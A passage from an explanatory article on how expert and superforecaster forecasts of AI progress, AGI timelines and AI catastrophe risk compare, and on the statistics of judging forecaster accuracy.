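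LEAP has also asked when AI will forecast better than superforecasters. FRI runs ForecastBench, a contest that compares the two, and published the panel's answers in February 2026. Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that FRI's summary had overstated how bullish the superforecasters were about AI. By July, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had reported that several models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. This doesn't show that the models forecast better, because a small difference may not show up until both have answered many more questions.

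### Near agreement on AGI

In the tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to pass a demanding Turing test in 2060, 15 years later than the median expert. In LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, the median year for AGI was 2047 among superforecasters, three years earlier than among experts.

FRI defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job. It must also cost no more than five times as much as a person doing the same work. Current systems could be extremely capable and still fail this test because they fall short in one occupation.

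The two dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. The experts' 50% chance by 2050 therefore implies an overall chance of about 40%. They gave a 75% chance by 2065 on the same condition, so their overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

LEAP's panelists are forecasting when more than half of them will agree that AGI exists. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks her colleagues will take five years to acknowledge it should answer 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute can at least check such an answer by asking the panel.

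An earlier LEAP question asked what percentage of panelists in 2030 would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress, and FRI reported the answers as if they were the probability of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows why these differ. A pollster who expects a small party to win 20% of the vote may think it has no chance of winning the election. Similarly, a panelist could be certain that progress will not be rapid and still expect 20% of the other panelists to say that it was. FRI corrected its report after the criticism.

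The agreement on AGI does not show that the tournament's two groups have changed their minds. LEAP has different members, a much wider group of experts and a different definition. But some of its own panelists have answered the same question twice, and the superforecasters among them have moved towards the experts. The question used a scale invented by the statistician Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by their effect on society from 1 to 10. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average level that they expected AI to reach by 2040 rose in both groups:

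| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| *Gap* | 0.36 | 0.17 |

The gap between the two groups halved in nine months, although FRI wasn't paying anyone to persuade the other side. Most individuals moved by less than one level. News about AI is the most likely explanation, since both groups moved in the same direction and the superforecasters had further to move.

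### Forecasts of harm

In LEAP's survey of May and June 2026, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert gave 62%, so superforecasters aren't always the less worried group. But this event is far smaller than the tournament's catastrophe, and people who think AI will cause serious accidents may still think it very unlikely to kill 800 million people.

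FRI used the tournament's definition of that larger outcome and asked experts to assume either slow or rapid progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

| Experts' median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
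| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even the 10% for rapid progress is below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave without any assumption about progress. LEAP's larger share of economists and policy researchers may explain some of the difference. In the slow scenario, the panel's experts gave about 2%, almost the same as the tournament's superforecasters.

Panelists disagreed about whether governments would step in before a disaster could grow that large. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, but this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

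## Whether short-run accuracy shows who is right about long-run risk

FRI hoped that the tournament's short-run questions would also help with the argument about extinction risk by 2100. If the people who forecast 2024 best had been clearly more or less worried about extinction than everyone else, readers would have had a reason to lean towards their view. FRI looked for such a pattern in the 2025 scoring and found none.

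### Accuracy on all 38 questions

The 38 resolved questions covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI. Raw scores on such a mixture are hard to compare because participants had to answer only a random selection of the short-run questions. Someone who drew hard ones would look worse than an equally good forecaster who drew easy ones. The usual remedy is to standardise the scores. For each question, the scorer takes the difference between a participant's penalty and the average penalty, then divides it by the standard deviation, which measures the typical spread of penalties. If the average is 0.30, the standard deviation is 0.10 and a participant gets 0.20, she is one standard deviation better than average on that question.

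The Forecasting Research Institute reports accuracy in standard deviations, but its summary doesn't give the formula. It equates 1.82 standard deviations with the distance from the 50th to the 3rd percentile, which suggests that one standard deviation is the typical spread in accuracy between individual participants.

On that scale, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 apart, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Even if it were real, a random member of the best group would beat a random member of the worst only about 55% of the time, assuming accuracy in each group follows a bell curve. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field scored almost the same. The public sample scored 1.82 below the median participant, so the questions could distinguish good forecasters from poor ones when the difference was large.

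Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI:

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The superforecasters expected 32 times as much carbon capture as there was, and the experts expected 60 times as much. As with AI, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters on both questions, but this time that made their forecasts less accurate.

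Individual forecasters also failed to beat two rules that require no judgement. One predicts that nothing will change, and the other extends the current trend. FRI explains this by noting that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

Forecasters who underestimate the chance of unlikely events can score well for a long time. Suppose ten unrelated disasters each have a true chance of 2%. There is an 82% chance that none of them happens. If none does, a forecaster who said 0% every time scores better than one who correctly said 2%. The first forecaster's score suffers only if a disaster occurs. A good record from a few quiet years is therefore weak evidence of good judgement about catastrophe. Predicting no change would have been a terrible rule for the MATH test, where the record score rose from 50% in mid-2022 to well over 80%.

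Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy far more than belonging to either group did. The median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, which on a bell curve means better than five individuals out of six. But FRI found only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and the median didn't beat trend extrapolation. The gain in accuracy is a good reason to prefer a median to one clever participant's opinion, but it doesn't show whether to prefer the superforecasters' median or the experts'.

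### Accuracy and worry

FRI divided the participants into four equal groups by short-run accuracy and compared each group's median estimates of various risks by 2100. The more accurate participants did not consistently give higher or lower estimates. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Karger had expected this. In the interview Rodriguez and Harris published, he called it "completely wishful thinking" to expect two years of results to show who was right.

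FRI's result rules out more or less depending on the number of people. With 169 participants and no real link between accuracy and worry, chance would produce a correlation between about −0.15 and 0.15 in 19 samples out of 20. The limit is roughly two divided by the square root of the number of people. A correlation near zero in a group this size is good evidence against a strong link between worry and *measured* accuracy, but a weak link would look much the same as none. For the 30 or so AI experts alone, the range would be −0.36 to 0.36.

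Measured accuracy is also a noisy guide to skill. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated a contest with 100 yes-or-no questions and 300 forecasters, whose typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the hundredth most accurate forecaster, and the best never won. The best forecasters gave nearly the same answers and so got nearly the same score. A few of the many slightly worse forecasters beat them because their errors happened to lean towards what occurred.

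In a simpler example from Aldous, every event has a true chance of 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time. A rival who says 40% or 60% at random has about a 15% chance of beating her over 100 questions. The same calculation gives the rival about a 30% chance over 38 questions, and nearly 40% over a dozen.

The tournament's scores may have been less noisy than that, because many of its questions asked for numbers, which give more information about a forecast than a yes or no. Aldous also assumed that forecasters' errors were unrelated to one another, which he admits is unrealistic. Skill does show over enough questions, since the original superforecasters stayed accurate for two years running over hundreds of them, but the tournament had only 38, and many participants answered fewer.

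Noise in the scores shrinks any real correlation. If only some of the variation in scores comes from lasting skill, the correlation that FRI can expect to see is the true one multiplied by the square root of that share. These figures are hypothetical:

| Share of variation that comes from skill | Expected result if the true correlation is 0.3 | Expected result if it is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
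| 50% | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.16 |

If skill accounted for 20% of the variation in accuracy, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.13, well within the range that chance produces. FRI could estimate skill's share by randomly splitting the 38 questions in half and checking whether people who did well on one half also did well on the other.

FRI had also recruited mostly people who were already good forecasters, and a correlation shrinks when a study covers only part of the range of skill. If skill and worry had a correlation of 0.5 among people in general, but skill varied only half as much among the participants, the correlation among the participants would be about 0.28, even with perfect measurement.

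Adding the public to the comparison doesn't solve this problem. The public sample was much less accurate than the superforecasters or the AI experts, but its median forecast for extinction from AI, 2%, lay between theirs. Comparing the public with the superforecasters suggests that better forecasters worry less about AI, while comparing it with the AI experts suggests that they worry slightly more.

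For AI risk, the accuracy score may cover the wrong subjects, since someone who is good at forecasting hydrogen prices may have no insight into AI. FRI's summary gives no separate correlation between accuracy on the AI questions and worry about AI. Such an analysis would have to look within each group, because the experts were both more accurate on AI and more worried about it. Pooling the groups could produce a correlation even if the most accurate experts were no more worried than the other experts.

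An AI-only analysis might well find little anyway, because the most and least worried thirds of participants had made similar short-run forecasts, as Karger noted before the scoring. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* likewise reports much more agreement about near-term AI than about its risks. Two people who give the same forecast for 2024 will be equally accurate whatever happens, so the result can't show which of them is right about long-run risk.

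Hadshar found that participants with better reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of AI risk, but those scores measure skill at predicting other people's opinions. FRI didn't find the same pattern when it measured accuracy against real events. Those accuracy scores are so noisy that the missing pattern only slightly weakens the case for the low estimates of the best reciprocal scorers.

### From AI benchmarks to extinction

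The experts' better forecasts of AI progress are the most relevant evidence that the scoring produced. Someone who wants to use them to defend the experts' figure for extinction needs several claims:

1. The experts forecast near-term AI progress better than the superforecasters did.
2. They did so because they understood AI better.
3. The same understanding helps with forecasts several decades ahead.
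4. Faster progress makes extinction by 2100 much more likely.
5. The experts are at least as good at judging whether AI would turn against people and whether people could stop it.
6. So their 3% deserves more weight than the superforecasters' 0.38%.

The scores support the claim about near-term progress, although the four AI results were closely related and both groups' forecasts were too low.

It is less clear that better understanding was the reason. Experts may expect fast progress in whatever technology they study, which would make their forecasts more accurate when it advances quickly and less accurate when it doesn't. The climate results fit that explanation, though the tournament had only nine climate experts. Benchmark forecasts also depend on things that have little to do with danger. According to Epoch AI, one likely reason forecasters underestimated AI's 2025 score on the Cybench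 security test is that many overestimated how reluctant companies would be to report high scores.

Whether this skill lasts for decades is even harder to test. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, points to some evidence that forecasting skill carries over from one topic to another, which is some reason to trust good short-range forecasters about the distant future. But it warns that long-range forecasts on many topics can share the same sources of error. The pandemic, for example, probably upset many unrelated predictions made in 2015. Hundreds of long-range forecasts may therefore provide only a few independent tests.

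The early years may also look alike whichever forecaster is right. Karger compared the problem to standing near the start of a curve without knowing whether it is flat or exponential. In an invented example, one quantity starts at 100 and grows by seven a year, while another starts at 100 and doubles every ten years. After two years they are at 114 and 115, so a forecaster who assumed the wrong curve could still be almost exactly right about 2024. After 78 years, the time from the tournament to 2100, the quantities are at 646 and about 22,000.

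*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months ahead, with separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. It suggests giving more weight to forecasters who do well, but calls extending such methods to long-range questions "an open problem".

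People disagree about how the speed of AI progress affects its danger. In LEAP, FRI's ongoing panel, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If someone who accepts both figures and treats the two scenarios as the only possibilities raises her probability of rapid progress from 20% to 60%, her estimate of catastrophe should rise from 3.6% to 6.8%.

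A typical superforecaster would have much less reason to change her mind. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' medians were a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 and a 1% chance of extinction if it arrived by then. Without assuming any date for AGI, the same people had put extinction from AI at 0.225%. These figures imply a risk of about 0.11% if AGI doesn't arrive by 2070. If the benchmark results persuaded her to double her probability of AGI to 26%, her estimate of extinction would rise only to about 0.34%. If she became certain of AGI by 2070, it would reach 1%, still a third of the experts' original 3%. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from different questions, but it shows that a superforecaster could accept the experts' view of AI progress and still put the risk of extinction well below their estimate.

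A technology's effects on society can be hard to work out even after it has spread. Karger pointed out that economists still don't know how much the internet has contributed to growth over the past 30 years. It is far easier to forecast AI's score on a mathematics test than to forecast how companies, governments and armies will use AI. None of the four AI results tested whether people can control a system more capable than they are.

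People who favour the experts can answer that the superforecasters' authority also comes from short-run questions, mostly about politics and economics. If success at forecasting AI benchmarks is no guide to 2100, then neither is success at forecasting foreign elections, and the superforecasters have no special claim to be believed about extinction. If short-run records do count, a record on AI should count for more than a record on subjects further from AI.

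This is a good reply, and it gives the experts some extra weight. Suppose someone starts undecided between the two groups and takes the AI results as favouring the experts by a factor of four, at the low end of the plausible range. She now thinks the experts are 80% likely to be the better guide to near-term progress. She also thinks there is a 50% chance that whichever group is the better guide to progress is also the better guide to extinction. Otherwise, the AI results have no bearing on extinction, and she remains undecided. Her confidence in the experts' extinction figure should rise from 50% to 65%, and her weighted average of the two groups' figures, 0.38% and 3%, should rise from 1.7% to 2.1%. If she thinks the skill has only a 10% chance of carrying over, the average rises to just under 1.8%.

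### The questions that resolve in 2030

The experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. This question can clearly show which group was more accurate only if the answer is yes.

Making Bostrom the judge avoids the vagueness that Open Philanthropy found in many long-range forecasts, but the answer then depends on his standards and on whether he comments publicly. He might call a system AGI when most researchers wouldn't, or decline to use the term. Even if he said AGI existed, that wouldn't show it was dangerous. If AGI had existed for a year without causing a disaster, some people would be reassured, and others would say that the danger begins with more capable systems.

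FRI will also score forecasts of the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, which the question defines by a long list of abilities instead of one person's judgement. The experts' range of plausible dates began in 2029 and the superforecasters' in 2035. If such a system appeared by 2030, both groups would be surprised, but the superforecasters more so. Only nine AI experts answered this question, so a couple of unusual forecasts could have changed their range.

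Several economic questions come closer to what the groups disagree about. They cover US spending on computer research and development, the share of US output that comes from software and information services, and the share of people in mostly rich countries who have or want a job. If that last share fell sharply, AI might be replacing workers on a large scale, which would make the experts' 25% chance of explosive growth look more reasonable. But an ageing population or a recession could also lower the share. A richer, more automated economy could also be safer or more dangerous.

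Other questions can't do much to show which group is more accurate. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* includes forecasts of spending on the largest AI training run in 2030, and both groups expected fairly slow growth. If spending turns out to be very high, both will have been wrong, and there will be little reason to prefer either. Both groups also expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030, so the result will hardly favour either group.

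The forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2030 can also be scored when that year arrives. The experts put the chance at 0.35% and the superforecasters at 0.01%. If no catastrophe happens, the result will favour the superforecasters by a factor of 1.003. It would take about 200 independent results of that kind to favour them by a factor of two. A catastrophe would favour the experts by a factor of 35.

The Forecasting Research Institute also plans to examine how accuracy on the early questions relates to accuracy over five to eight years, and whether people who do well over the longer period have different views of extinction. If the people who were best at forecasting 2024 are no better than the others at forecasting 2030, there will be little reason to trust them more about 2100. If they are still better, the case for relying on track records will be stronger, but the value of a record could keep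 fading after 2030. For example, a record from 2024 that lost a fifth of its value every six years would retain 80% of it in 2030 but only about 6% in 2100.
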